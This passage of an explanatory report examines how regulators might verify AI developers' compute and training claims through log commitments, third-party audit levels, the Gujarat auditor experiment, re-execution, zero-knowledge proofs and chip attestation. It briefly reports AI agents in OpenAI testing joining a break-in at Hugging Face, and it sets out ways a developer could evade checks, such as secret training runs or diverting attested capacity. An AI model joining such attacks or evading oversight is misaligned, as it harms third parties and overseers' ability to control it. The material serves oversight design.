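The nightly roots prevent a developer from relabelling jobs after the fact. Suppose a developer sets aside half its chips for serving each day. If even a tenth of that serving is genuine, it can't cross the threshold, so it can't serve customers honestly for the first three days and still cross. It would have to start mislabelling jobs by early on the third day, long before it could know how the month would end, whereas without the log it could wait until the thirtieth day to decide.

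A developer that planned the deception from the start does not face this obstacle. It would need about 3.3 million false entries, but its software could write them automatically, and nothing in the log would contradict them. The log also would not reveal chips missing from the list, computing done in earlier months, or a counter that reads 5% low.

### Proposals for AI chips

Some researchers want chips, rather than the developer, to write the records. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think inspectors of data centres would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorised training. They also discuss chips that would report unauthorised use automatically. They caution that such methods may need more research and that nobody has yet established how well some would work in practice.

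Ruiloba Portilla describes a related proposal in which a chip signs a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. This would stop the developer from writing whatever it liked in the log, but the regulator would have to trust the chip's supplier and the chip's security. Researchers have broken the security features of some chips, and a manufacturer can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Devices on the data centre's network cables could make commitments without relying on the chips, though someone would have to vet those devices too.

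Where a law relies on a developer's own report, requiring the developer to send the regulator a root each night would protect the underlying records from later editing. The developer's existing servers could compute the root, so regulators would not have to wait for new chips to get this protection.

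## What does a third-party audit establish, and when does it fail?

A developer that sends a regulator a fingerprint of its job log every night can't rewrite the log later, but someone still has to check whether the entries were true. The regulator may lack the engineers for this, and the developer may not want a government to read its training code and customer contracts. A third-party auditor is an outside organisation that examines such confidential material and publishes only a conclusion. Readers then depend less on the developer's word, but they have to trust that the auditor is honest and skilled and that the developer showed it enough.

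Financial auditors use two standard levels of assurance. In a full audit of a company's annual accounts, the auditor aims for reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no error big enough to change a reader's decisions. The auditor tests the company's internal controls, writes to banks and customers to confirm balances, and examines a sample of transactions. If satisfied, the auditor states that the accounts give a fair picture. In a review, which is less thorough and often used for half-year figures, the auditor aims only for limited assurance. The auditor mainly questions managers and looks for figures that don't fit together, then reports having found nothing to suggest a serious error.

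A clean result is stronger evidence when the check was more likely to find a problem. Suppose that one company in five has seriously false accounts, that a review would catch 30% of them and a full audit 90%, and that neither raises false alarms. The chance that a company's accounts are false then falls from 20% to about 15% after a clean review, and to about 2% after a clean audit.

### Four levels for AI companies

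Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale, with four AI Assurance Levels, for companies that build the most capable AI systems. At each higher level, the auditor has more access, works for longer and relies less on what the company says.

| Level | Access | Duration | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can miss | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; an outline of its safeguards; written statements from the company | A few weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems and training runs, any deliberate concealment | The company's statements are largely true |
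| 2, moderate | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of how the company divided its computing; interviews in several departments | Months at least | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one product | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | The sample is representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
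| 3, high | Full access to all models and training data; detailed records of computing; authority to examine anything | Several years | The auditor can see every major training run, and no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception through compromised monitoring equipment or collusion; tampered hardware | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
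| 4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs throughout, short-notice inspections and several independently chosen teams | Continuous | Logs and signed statements from the chips confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | The designers of the scheme foresaw every practical way to cheat |

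Some outside testers had already reached level 1 when Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026. Under the standards of some other fields, such work wouldn't count as an audit, but it is better evidence than a company's self-assessment. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

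At level 2 the auditor gathers most of its evidence directly. It re-runs a sample of the company's tests, checks that the model it examined is the one customers use, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. This can expose a company that was careless or published only its most favourable test results. A company that set out to deceive the auditor could still succeed, because it would know which records the auditor relied on and could prepare them.

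Auditors seriously try to rule out deliberate deception only at level 3 and above. Brundage and colleagues judged that nobody could yet do this, and thought level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time. They estimated that, with large investments, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but marked both dates as uncertain. Level 3 would require a reliable account of all the company's computing and an auditor paid by someone other than the company. Level 4 would suit an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to exploit any gap. Its auditors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering and offer rewards to staff who reported unexplained computing.

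The audits companies could commission in 2026 were therefore much better at catching mistakes than lies. A government that suspected a developer of lying about its training could not have used such an audit to settle whether it had.

An auditor can learn something from a company's refusal to grant access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company has no good reason for refusing, as financial auditors do under existing standards. Milgrom's sceptical regulator treats withheld information in a similar way, but this proposal makes an exception for a company that has a real secret to protect.

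### A sound finding that misleads

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still give readers a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole.

Alongside a well-known chatbot, an AI company may run unreleased research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools that can do things the public product can't. An auditor may correctly find that the chatbot is well controlled while the company runs a riskier system that the audit didn't cover. Auditors can also easily end up examining the system with the clearest documentation, and the riskiest system may have very little.

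The system can also change after the audit. Without changing the audited model, the company may loosen a filter, connect the model to a new tool, or route some users to a different model. The auditor's results then no longer describe the system in use. Even if nothing changes, components that are safe when tested separately can be unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may carry them out in small steps when software lets it act by itself for hours.

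Security has the same problem. A company may protect its public service well but leave the stored model poorly guarded. A thief who copied the model could run it without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. A company that can't account for its own computing may be disorganised or may be hiding something, and either matters to an auditor. But a whole company is far harder to examine than one product, and at the levels of audit feasible in 2026, the auditor had to take much about the company on trust.

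### An audit of the 10,000 chips

A level 1 audit would reveal almost nothing about the month of computing in the running example. An auditor that sends questions to a finished model can measure what the model does but not how many operations went into training it, so the auditor would have to repeat the developer's figure.

At level 2 the auditor could see how the developer divided its computing and ask for the records behind individual jobs. If the training run had crossed the legal threshold, about 93% of the computing labelled "serving" would have been training. The chance that three serving entries picked at random were all genuine would then be 0.07³, or about 1 in 3,000. Three entries would therefore be enough to catch the mislabelling, provided the auditor could recognise a false one. An engineer's honest labelling mistake would probably be obvious from the code, but a developer that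 planned the deception might have prepared records of invented customer requests.

The auditor could also start with the customers and look for the $2.6 million of genuine sales that would rule out a crossing on this month's computing at this site. Unlike a regulator that sees only invoices, an auditor with enough access could check the model's size directly, confirm the sales with customers in confidence, and publish only the conclusion that at least a tenth of the serving was real.

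This is probably the most useful thing an auditor could do for the regulator, but a dishonest developer could try to defeat it by setting up a few companies, having them buy $2.6 million of service, and paying the money back to them by another route. To detect this, the auditor would have to find out who owned the customers. Even then, a level 2 audit would not reveal an undisclosed training run at another site.

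### Gujarat: the auditor's paymaster

Access helps only if the auditor reports what it finds. Some of the strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under one part of the scheme, the plant hired a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

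Plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors apparently did not take all the readings they reported, even though the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor that filed false reports. The rules also limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant.

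Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants required to submit these private audits in two regions of the state, randomly placed 233 under new rules for two years, and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

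Near the end of the second year, the researchers also checked the accuracy of the old system by sending the colleges to a sample of plants audited under the old rules. They had not warned the auditors that this might happen. For particles in smoke, those auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit.

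Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely passed 28.8% of readings. Under the new rules the rate was 23.4 percentage points lower, at about 5%. At the plants under the old rules, about 44% of readings were actually over the limit. If auditors never failed a clean reading, they passed roughly two in three violations under the old rules and about one in seven under the new rules.

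Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the difference was not simply due to better auditors joining the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator usually kept the harshest ones, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had less reason to clean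 up.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements, because every plant under the new rules got all four at once. Duflo and colleagues think each part depended on the others. Without random assignment, plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor, and without repeat measurements, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and done no more work. They did find that reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and that auditors under the old rules reported more accurately after the colleges had re-measured one of their plants. Both findings are weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers did not randomly assign the bonus or the timing of those visits.

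The new rules did not end false reporting, and they were tested for only two years. Duflo and colleagues note that the colleges checking the auditors might eventually have begun to collude with them.

Checking an auditor of AI systems in this way would also be harder. Repeated measurements of the same chimney with the same method should give similar numbers, but two teams may test an AI system in different ways and honestly disagree. The company may also have changed the system between their visits, so it would at least have to preserve the exact version and settings that the first team examined.

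### Andersen and Enron

Even a large, prestigious auditor with a great deal to lose from a ruined reputation can fail. Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships outside its accounts, and Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen employees destroyed documents about Enron as the scandal broke. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the next year.

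In 2002 Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It also put auditors under an oversight body that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, supported a rule that would have forced companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left it out. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar oversight body for AI auditors.

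### What AI companies allowed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, published one of the early outside reviews. It assessed a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was very low but had doubts about some of the argument and evidence. Because Anthropic supplied the internal evidence, METR's agreement is stronger support for Anthropic's reasoning than for the underlying facts.

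In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In its report that August, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The investigators were better placed than most auditors because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, so OpenAI could not have claimed that its records showed nothing unusual. But they still needed OpenAI's permission to see those records.

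Embedded evaluators are meant to give outsiders a more permanent view of an AI company. They work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would be its first partner for this work. It includes testing models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

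With that much access, evaluators could notice an unreleased model or internal tool that an auditor of one product would miss. But Accenture's independence is open to question, because it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. In December 2025, it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help large companies use Claude, so publishing a damaging finding about Claude may hurt Accenture's own sales. Andersen had a similar conflict of interest at Enron, where it earned more from other work than from the audit. Accenture may still report its findings fairly, but outsiders have no record of its work as an embedded evaluator by which to judge.

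Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for now, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic says it would prefer that governments or a pooled fund eventually pay. Accenture may work for other developers, and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators. Anthropic was also discussing a pilot with nonprofits, including METR, that would use their own resources. Several evaluators with different sources of income would be more reassuring than one, particularly if they could compare what they had seen.

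### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors who want to know what happens in practice have to talk to employees. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It said the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described in public, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors. The alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation,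 according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR.

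Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence. The company may have had good grounds, since auditors get confidential access only if staff and auditors respect its limits. But an employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong also doesn't know what is safe to tell an auditor, and may say very little. A company that invites auditors could avoid much of this problem by agreeing with them in writing, before the audit starts, on what its staff may discuss.

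### For and against audits that the developer pays for

The case against third-party audits is that an auditor who depends on the client has a reason to please it. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes a California legislator, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who says evaluators have told her they must be careful if they want AI companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for a favourable rating. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool.

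Several arguments support the present arrangement. The company creates the risk, so it seems fair that it should pay for the checking. No alternative is settled yet, and an AI company that had to wait for a public fund might go unaudited in the meantime. An auditor that stays with a company for years also learns how it works. Duflo and colleagues accept that short random assignments might therefore suit financial audits less well than pollution audits. They also expect reputation to matter more in a market with few auditors, although they doubt it is enough without oversight.

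A company that invites an auditor may cooperate more fully than one that has to accept one. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations assessed only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, however, worries that companies will arrange voluntary tests mainly to reassure the public.

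Auditors depend on companies for access as well as money. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. An auditor with its own funding would still feel this pressure, because it needs the company's permission to see anything. A common fund would therefore not make auditors independent if companies could still choose whom to admit. But a company could keep paying for its audits without gaining much influence if someone else chose the auditor, fixed the fee and checked the work. The Gujarat experiment is consistent with this view but cannot confirm it, because it changed the source of the money and these other arrangements at the same time.

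In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked companies to use evaluators who control what they publish and disclose conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. They did not ask companies to stop paying evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio also reported that nearly 30 countries had backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

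### California's audit laws

In September 2026 California adopted two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These laws help companies and regulators find a qualified auditor, but they do not by themselves require the largest developers to be audited for safety.

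Governor Gavin Newsom then issued an executive order to speed up both. The responsible agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In the order, Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the law should go further. The options include stationing a verification organisation inside each leading AI company and having outsiders check the safety documents that developers already have to file with the state, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

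Newsom presented the group's recommendations on 18 November. They would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, against minimum standards set by the state, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would license auditors and could withdraw the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or lacked technical skill. The experts also recommend that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies no longer pick their own. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, and developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.

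If California assigned the auditors, it would adopt one of the main features of the Gujarat experiment. Licences alone would probably achieve less, since Gujarat's auditors already needed certificates that the regulator could withdraw, and many reported falsely anyway. The recommendations that CalMatters lists do not include random repeat checks of an auditor's work, which let the regulator in Gujarat find out whether an auditor was telling the truth. Legislators could add them when they turn the recommendations into bills, which they can introduce from 7 December 2026.

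## Can a computation be checked without trusting whoever ran it?

A regulator can check an AI developer's computing by running part of a job again, much as engineering colleges in Gujarat checked whether pollution auditors were telling the truth by repeating some of their readings at the same plants. A program that starts from the same data and settings should give nearly the same result months later, whoever runs it, whereas a plant's smoke changes from week to week.

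Re-execution requires the developer to show someone its code, data and model. Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware attestation could give a regulator similar evidence while keeping them secret. With any of these methods, the regulator no longer has to take the developer's word for what a declared job did, but it has to trust something else.

### Running part of the training again

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers its behaviour depends on, in a long series of steps. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves copies of the weights (checkpoints) during training, along with the order of the data and the settings. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next one and compares the result with the saved copy. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explored how governments could use such checks to enforce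 rules on large training runs.

*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, builds on proof-of-learning:

1. The scientist divides the run into segments of a fixed number of steps and commits to the checkpoints.
2. A random draw that nobody could have predicted before the commitment picks some of the segments.
3. The scientist keeps the files for those segments and deletes the rest.
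4. The verifier repeats each chosen segment and measures how far its final weights are from the committed ones, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

Deleting files matters because checkpoints are large. If the model in the running example has 100 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, one copy of its weights takes up 200 gigabytes.

The length of the segments also affects the regulator's chance of catching fraud. Suppose the training run has 100,000 steps and the regulator has enough compute to repeat 1% of them, which would keep about 50 of the example's chips busy for a month. It could repeat 10 segments of 100 steps or 100 segments of 10 steps. If the developer faked 5% of the segments, the regulator would miss the fraud 60% of the time with the long segments (0.95¹⁰) but only 0.6% of the time with the short ones (0.95¹⁰⁰). The short segments require the developer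 to save ten times as many checkpoints.

Random checks can still miss a single large fraud. A developer could train a model at another site for months, then write a record in which the weights jump from their random starting values to the half-finished model within one segment. If the other 9,999 segments were genuine, 100 random checks would miss the false one 99% of the time.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) studies a way to choose which intervals of training to repeat when checking fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The provider seals a record of how much the weights changed in each interval and how large the model's errors were, and the auditor uses rankings of the intervals on these measures to decide which to repeat. An interval with a sudden jump would rank at or near the top. But a developer that knew the ranking rule could spread a fraud over many small changes, so a regulator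 should probably also have some intervals chosen at random.

A record may pass these checks and still not describe the real training. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Even an exact replay confirms only that a verifier can regenerate the record, not that the claimed training produced it.

A regulator can reduce this problem by checking both ends of the run. It can supply the random number from which the software generates the starting weights, and it can compare the last checkpoint with the model that customers use. If the starting weights match that number, the last checkpoint matches the customers' model, and the segments in between are genuine, the run accounts for all the training of that model's weights. The regulator would then know whether the model had already been trained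 in earlier months or in another building, which the developer's records for a single month do not show.

### Why an honest repeat gives different numbers

A verifier can't simply demand identical results, because computers round their numbers, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

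Different chips split long sums in different ways, and even the same chip may add the numbers in a different order when it is handling more requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same prompt 1,000 times through the same software. The model gave 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the most likely next token.

A developer can force its chips to add in a fixed order. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, says this is difficult to deploy in optimised training systems, partly because it can raise costs. The verifier could also imitate the original chip's rounding. According to *ReplayAudit*, *Hawkeye* (2026) exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's AI chips on an ordinary processor. Otherwise the verifier has to decide how large a difference between the two results to tolerate.

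Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to set this tolerance for a model's answers. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier that knows the random numbers can work out which token it would have picked. In their tests, the provider and the verifier agreed on more than 98% of tokens.

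Where the provider's token differs from the verifier's, the verifier measures how much lower the provider's token scores than its own. A small gap is probably due to rounding, while a large gap suggests a different model or different settings. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold, which it sets beforehand by running the declared model on hardware it trusts.

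Within 300 tokens, this test almost perfectly separated a normal model from one with its weights compressed to 4 bits, a common way of saving money. It scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means that every batch from the compressed model looked more suspicious than every batch from the normal one. Checking a text also takes less computation than generating it, because a model can read a finished text three to five times faster than it can write one.

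*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's internal values instead. For every 32 tokens, the provider stores a 258-byte record of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, since rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. In tests on three models, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. However, Ong and colleagues chose their thresholds after studying the errors in honest runs, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method misses smaller changes such as compressed weights.

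They also point out that a cheating provider could produce a text some other way, run it through the declared model and record the correct internal values. This would show the verifier that the model could process the text, but not that the model generated it. The test based on shared random numbers is better at catching this.

A wider tolerance makes cheating harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues tested one model with a tolerance wide enough to accept honest results from two types of Nvidia chip, they found it harder to detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words. The test worked much better when the chips matched. A regulator that wants sensitive checks therefore needs to know which chips the developer used or have similar ones.

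### Proofs that keep the model secret

A verifier can sometimes check a calculation with far less work than the calculation took. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = P, where

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8] and P = [19 22; 43 51],

with a semicolon separating the rows. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, say r = (1, 2). It first multiplies B by r, which gives (17, 23), and then multiplies A by the result, which gives (63, 143). But P times r is (63, 145), so the claimed product is false. The last entry should have been 50. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a trillion small multiplications and this check only 300 million.

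Zero-knowledge proofs combine such shortcuts with secrecy. The developer commits to its secret weights w, then proves that a public program C, run with those weights on an input x, produces the output y; that is, C(x, w) = y. The verifier checks the proof without seeing w.

The verifier's work can be very quick, but the developer's is slower because its software has to express the whole calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, then do cryptographic work on all of them. Karvonen and colleagues report that Sun and colleagues' zkLLM system (2024) took 803 seconds on a graphics chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues give 803 seconds as the time needed to check a proof, but this is probably a mix-up, since fast checking is one of the main attractions of these systems.

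Both teams repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer at this speed would take about 18 days. The estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. A model can process a finished text in one pass, so proving the answer may take much less time.

A regulator can ask for proofs of a random sample of answers rather than all of them. If 1% of a developer's answers were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false answer about 95% of the time. At 803 seconds each, 300 proofs would take 67 hours on one chip. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works roughly like this, with full proofs for a sample of answers and a hash chain for the rest.

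Proving training is harder because the developer also has to prove how each step changed the weights. The VeriLoRA system (2026) has done this for a light form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model, taking about 250 seconds per step. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a whole training run with existing methods would take around 500,000 times as much work as the training itself. At that rate, the 10,000 chips in the example would need about 20,000 years to prove half a month of training.

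### The 2026 claim about frontier training

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design could avoid nearly all of this cost. Their proposal combines proofs with re-execution:

1. Before training, the developer commits to a description of the procedure, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, its chips hash selected intermediate results at every step. A device on the network cables separately hashes the data passing between servers.
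3. The verifier picks a step, and the developer runs that step again on its own chips.
4. The developer proves that a random sample of the resulting numbers match the earlier hashes and follow correctly from one another.

The fast matrix check shown above can reject an honest result when numbers are rounded, because it adds them in a different order. The new design therefore checks individual entries, including how the chip rounded them. If it checks 4,605 random entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the matrix's entries is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Checking a sample instead of every entry makes the proof roughly 100,000 times smaller.

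Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that making training checkable would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million run for a model with 405 billion parameters. Most of the increase comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order. They measured this part of the increase at 1.6–8.2%, but only for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. They estimate that proving one complete training step would take about 7 hours on 1,024 chips, and that a mixture of small and large checks throughout the run would cost about $326,000.

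They think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months. However, nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass (the part of training that calculates how to change the weights) for a full language model using the chips' actual arithmetic. They call this the riskiest step and say they would have to redesign the system if it fails. They also list twelve other open problems.

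The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several sites, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Several very large models have this structure, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Chips also occasionally make silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a training run of this size. A regulator that tolerated no errors would accuse honest developers, but tolerating some might let a developer disguise deliberate changes as errors. The word "possible" in the title therefore refers to a detailed engineering plan that is not ready for a regulator to use in 2026.

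Scaramuzza and colleagues say that zero-knowledge auditing relocates trust instead of eliminating it. With a working system, the regulator would no longer rely on the developer's honesty about the proven statement, but would have to trust the cryptography, the software that implements it and the link between the proof and the right model. Some proof systems also start with secret numbers that someone must generate and then destroy, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

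A practical weakness is that a company could commit to an approved model, prove everything the regulator asks about it, and serve customers a different one. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest addressing this with evidence from the running service, such as hardware attestation.

### Chips that sign reports about their software

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how attestation works on commercial chips. TEEs are trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that keep a program and its data private from the machine's operator. The process has five steps:

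1. In the factory, the maker puts a unique secret key into the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software as it loads.
3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can reply with an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hash, details of its built-in software and the random number.
5. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to a certificate from the maker, and compares the hash with that of the software it approved.

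Attestation is much closer to everyday use than proofs of training are. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI services on it, and Nvidia's H100 AI chip supports it. These companies want to convince customers that even the company running the service can't read their data, so they have a commercial reason to improve the technology.

The regulator first has to trust the chip's maker, because anyone who controls the keys the maker uses to certify chips could produce a valid report about software that never ran, even without a chip. The regulator also has to trust the factory and everyone who handled the chip afterwards.

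Physical custody is another problem, because the developer normally keeps the chips in its own building. In 2025, researchers with physical access broke attestation on commercial chips. Locked cages and cameras help against a rogue employee, but much less against a developer that wants to cheat.

A genuine report can also leave out something important. The hash may not cover a setting that changes how the program behaves, and someone may alter the program after it starts. Gloria Z notes that the security company Trail of Bits stressed such gaps in its audit of WhatsApp's design. The regulator also needs to inspect the program's source code and confirm that this code produces the software with that hash. Otherwise the regulator knows that the chip loaded a particular program, but not what that program does.

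Even a perfect report about one program doesn't cover the rest of the machine. Cloud computers often run several virtual machines, which act as separate computers but share hardware. An operator could show the regulator a virtual machine running approved software while running another beside it. Gloria Z gives the example of a site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that secretly diverts 1% of its capacity. With the chips at full speed, the diverted capacity would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in about 100 days. At the 40% used in the running example, it would take about 290 days.

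### A second processor to watch the AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a proposed way to close some of these gaps. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt them and sign statements about what the chip did. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

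The guarantee processors on many chips might combine their records to confirm that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, without revealing the exact figure or the model's design. They could also confirm that nobody had trained a model above the limit on a particular set of these devices, which an ordinary attestation report about one virtual machine can't establish. If the owner or a group of governments also wanted enforcement, they could program the processors to block certain jobs.

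Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival states can examine it. States would still have to monitor the factories, because finished chips might not follow the design even if it is harmless. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking sample chips apart and comparing them with the published design. Other states wouldn't have to trust the device's owner, but they would have to trust the enclosure and the monitoring of the device's manufacture.

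In April 2025 this was still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected strong physical security and good verification software to take several years to develop. They thought early versions might be less secure. Developers could start with modified network cards, seals, cameras and the attestation features of existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who favour cryptographic proofs, estimated that custom verification chips would take six to ten years.

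### Checking the declared month

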